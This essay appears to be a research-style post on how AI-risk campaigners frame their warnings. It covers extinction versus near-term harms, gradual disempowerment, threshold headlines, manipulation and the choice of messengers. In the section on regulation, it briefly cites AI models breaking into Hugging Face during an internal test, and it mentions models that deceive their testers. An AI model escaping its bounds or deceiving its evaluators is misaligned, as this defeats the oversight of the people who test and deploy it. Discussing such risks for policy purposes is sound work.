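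The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives no date, so a missed deadline cannot prove it wrong. But if a company sells something it calls superintelligence and nobody dies, many people will think the warning was wrong.

Campaigners can partly protect themselves by also making predictions that people can check. *The AI people have been right a lot* credits the AI safety community with correctly predicting how fast AI would progress. That record makes its members more credible about what AI will be able to do, but adds less to their credibility about whether AI will cause a disaster.

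People who warn about AI risk can also give a probability. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) found across several studies that people trust scientists more when they see them as open to being wrong. Unfortunately, Rode and Fischbeck found that apocalyptic forecasts that mentioned uncertainty were less visible online, so the more trustworthy warnings may reach fewer people. In any case, the probability should be the one the speaker believes. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10% should say 10%, which is alarming enough, but Soares, whose estimate is higher, would mislead people if he said 10% to sound reasonable.

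### Starting with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concerns about jobs, children and other familiar harms will merge, as worries about dirty air, vanishing species and energy supplies merged into the environmental movement. Public anger about chatbots and suicide might then produce mandatory testing, independent audits, liability rules and whistleblower protections, which could later apply to more dangerous systems. This assumes that people can generalise from one harm to the next.

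Near-term harms are more credible because many are already happening. They also attract people who reject the extinction argument. One reader of *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* calls extinction risk "massively overblown" and would not join a movement solely about it, but would join one about the damage AI does now.

The post supports its case with a less convincing comparison. About 300 people joined a London march in February 2026, which the post presents as a protest about extinction, while over 1,800 signed a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania. But signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, and the march was not only about extinction. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the organisers included Pull the Plug, a group concerned with existing harms, and the two groups were present in equal numbers. If anything, the march shows that people with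 different worries can campaign together without hiding them.

The main objection to this strategy is that it is a bait and switch. A parent who joins a campaign to protect children from chatbots may feel used on learning that its leaders mainly want to prevent a takeover. ControlAI has faced this accusation over an earlier campaign against deepfakes. In the comments on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, a critic who also worries about extinction called that campaign misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. The post's author denied that it was misleading. If allies suspect a hidden motive, AI companies will surely tell voters there is one.

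Supporters reply that there is no switch if both groups want the same law. The parent gets a safety test, and so does the person worried about a takeover. How well this works depends on the law. Here are some rough judgments:

| Rule | Use against near harms | Use against alignment risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age limits on chatbots | Keeps some children away from them | Almost none |
| Testing before release | Finds chatbots that encourage self-harm | Can find models that deceive their testers, if the tests look for this |
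| Incident reporting | Brings harm to users to light | Brings escapes to light, if the rule covers models inside the company |
| Whistleblower protection | Lets staff reveal ignored complaints | Lets staff reveal ignored warnings |

The conditions in the last column matter because a reporting rule that covered only products on sale would have missed OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face during an internal test. A campaign that starts with children therefore has to ask for broad rules from the beginning. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that it could otherwise stall at age limits or symbolic bans, which might calm the public without making regulators any more able to deal with dangerous systems.

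*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a law that covers far more than the concern that prompted it. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died, her father drew attention to the harmful posts that Instagram had shown her. The debate then shifted from harmful content to how companies design their platforms, and the government later extended the law to AI chatbots. But the Act still regulates what people encounter online, and requiring tests of AI models for unintended aims would be a much bigger step.

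American states provide a closer test of whether concern about narrow harms leads to broad rules. California passed SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risk, and a separate law on companion chatbots in the same session. New York and Illinois have since adopted laws on the most powerful models, and Illinois requires annual independent audits. Concern about children may have made legislators more willing to regulate AI in general, but California did not address catastrophic risk through its chatbot law. The post itself describes the step from narrow harms to broad rules as unproven.

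The strategy can be honest if campaigners care about the harm they start with and are open about their other reasons. An organisation could say, "We want these tests because chatbots have hurt children, and because we think later systems could be far more dangerous." Engagious's second script similarly combined near-term harms and catastrophe, and it did well with both conservatives and liberals, so campaigners may not lose much support by giving both reasons.

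### Warning about a slow loss of control

A campaign based on Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment would have to assume that people want a say in how society works even when they are comfortable, and that they can take a trend seriously before it causes a disaster.

People who believe we are most likely to lose control of AI gradually can honestly describe the risk that way. This description also starts from things people can check, such as whether a bank employee can still change a decision. But the claim that many small losses of control will add up to an irreversible one is a forecast, and it needs as much justification as a forecast of a takeover.

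The best available evidence on public interest is indirect. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, voters lean towards worrying more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control. A message about gradual loss of control could appeal to both worries, since losing economic influence is part of how people would lose control. It may also interest businesses, as the foundation found that 86% of business owners and executives thought full ownership and control of the AI systems they use should be a priority. However, they probably want independence from their suppliers rather than more public power over business.

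This message leads to policies that keep people involved, such as human review of important decisions. European data protection law already gives people a right to human review of many fully automated decisions, including some loan refusals. Such rules could limit the damage from a misaligned system, because staff who can overrule it have a chance to correct it, even though the rules do not make the system share human aims. Alignment research alone, however, would not prevent gradual disempowerment, since perfectly obedient systems could also make workers and taxpayers unnecessary.

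### Turning a trend into a headline

Gradual loss of control has no obvious moment for a journalist to report. The frozen lake experiment suggests addressing this by showing when a slow change crosses a threshold.

In an invented example, a bank uses AI to decide on loans, and its staff can overrule 90% of the decisions. Each year, that share falls by four percentage points.

| Years since the start | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
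| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff can overrule | 90% | 82% | 74% | 66% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| Below half? | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The middle row shows a trend that would be unlikely to make the news in any particular year. From the bottom row, a campaigner could take a headline in the eleventh year: "Bank staff can no longer overrule most loan decisions." Both rows are accurate, but the headline may suggest a sudden change that year, even though the share fell by the same four points as in every other year.

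The choice of threshold is also arbitrary. The share falls below three-quarters in year 4 and below two-thirds in year 6, so a campaigner who waits to see the data can pick the threshold that puts the turning point in a convenient year. It would be fairer to choose the threshold in advance, explain the choice, and publish the whole trend alongside it. If the figures come from a survey with a 3-point margin of error, nobody can be sure whether the share first fell below half in year 10 or year 11.

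Some thresholds do mark a real change. Suppose the bank dismisses the last employees who know how to assess a loan without the AI. From then on it cannot simply turn the system off, even if the official share of decisions that staff can overrule is still 60%. Germany passed a similar point when it began dismantling its reactors. The most useful thresholds for AI would tell people when a choice is about to become difficult to reverse:

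- the last date on which a hospital could still run for a week without its AI systems
- the point at which a regulator can no longer check a company's AI without using that company's AI
- the point at which a government could no longer pay its bills if tax from AI companies stopped

These are all harder to measure than the 50% line, and researchers would have to agree on how to define them before anyone could use them in a campaign.

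A threshold can also discourage action once society has crossed it. For years, climate campaigners used 1.5 degrees of warming as a limit. An essay published by Resilience calls the campaign unsuccessful because the world has overshot that limit. Each further fraction of a degree still does damage, but people who thought of 1.5 degrees as the edge of a cliff may conclude that it is too late to act. The headline in the bank example should therefore come with a demand that still makes sense at 46%, such as a legal minimum for human review.

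### When framing becomes manipulation

Every message emphasises some facts and leaves out others, so framing can't be wrong in itself. Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, but many describe it as influence that bypasses a person's judgement through trickery or pressure.

One practical test is whether a message would still work if the audience knew why the speaker chose it. A parent who hears "we talk about children because most people understand that danger best" can still decide that the danger is real. A campaign against deepfakes would fail the test if its organisers did not think deepfakes mattered much. The bank headline would also fail if the campaigner had tried ten possible thresholds and reported only the one the bank had just crossed.

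People who speak plainly can also put undue pressure on others. In MIRI's essay, Soares suggests asking dismissive people what they think they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies do not. Expert opinion is relevant evidence, but the question can also shame people into agreeing. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* sensibly prefers statements that leave the listener free to disagree over claims about what "we can all agree" on.

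Campaigners who exaggerate alignment risk make it harder for the public to tell a real emergency from a tactic, and the people who take the risk most seriously have the most to lose from that. This is a reason not to exaggerate, even when the stakes are so high that good consequences might seem to justify it.

### Different parties and different messengers

A message can win support for its cause in one party and lose it in another. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction did especially well with Trump voters in the Seismic test, while fear of extinction has grown among liberals but not conservatives. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* warns that if AI safety becomes one party's cause, the other will turn against it, as happened with climate policy in America.

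Campaigners could respond by giving each party's supporters a different message. That is honest as long as every version is true and none contradicts another, but a single message is safer because opponents have no differences to expose. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* reports that some language works for supporters of both Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, and the Greens. In America, voters from both parties have united against data centres, though mostly over local costs.

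AI scientists are not ideal messengers. Using American surveys from 2023 to 2025, *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists* found that people viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. On that question, AI scientists scored 2.33 on a 5-point scale in 2025, while climate scientists scored 2.99, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts*. But political views affected opinions of AI scientists less than opinions of climate scientists, so AI scientists may be able to speak to supporters of both parties. Their poor score could even help them criticize the industry, since people who already suspect that AI has unintended consequences may believe an AI scientist who confirms it.

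Company leaders have a similar problem. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, which Trippenbach and colleagues describe, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Executives' warnings did not convince the conservatives in Engagious's focus groups, even though such warnings go against the companies' interests, which should make them more believable.

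Former military and security officials may be more persuasive to conservatives. Soares approached about seven national security professionals for comments on his book, and five praised it strongly. This shows that some of them will deliver the message, but not how voters would respond. Researchers could test this by giving Republicans and Democrats the same warning under the name of a retired general, an AI scientist, a union leader or a bereaved parent. In the experiment on AI's energy use, it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message, so the choice of messenger may matter less than campaigners expect.
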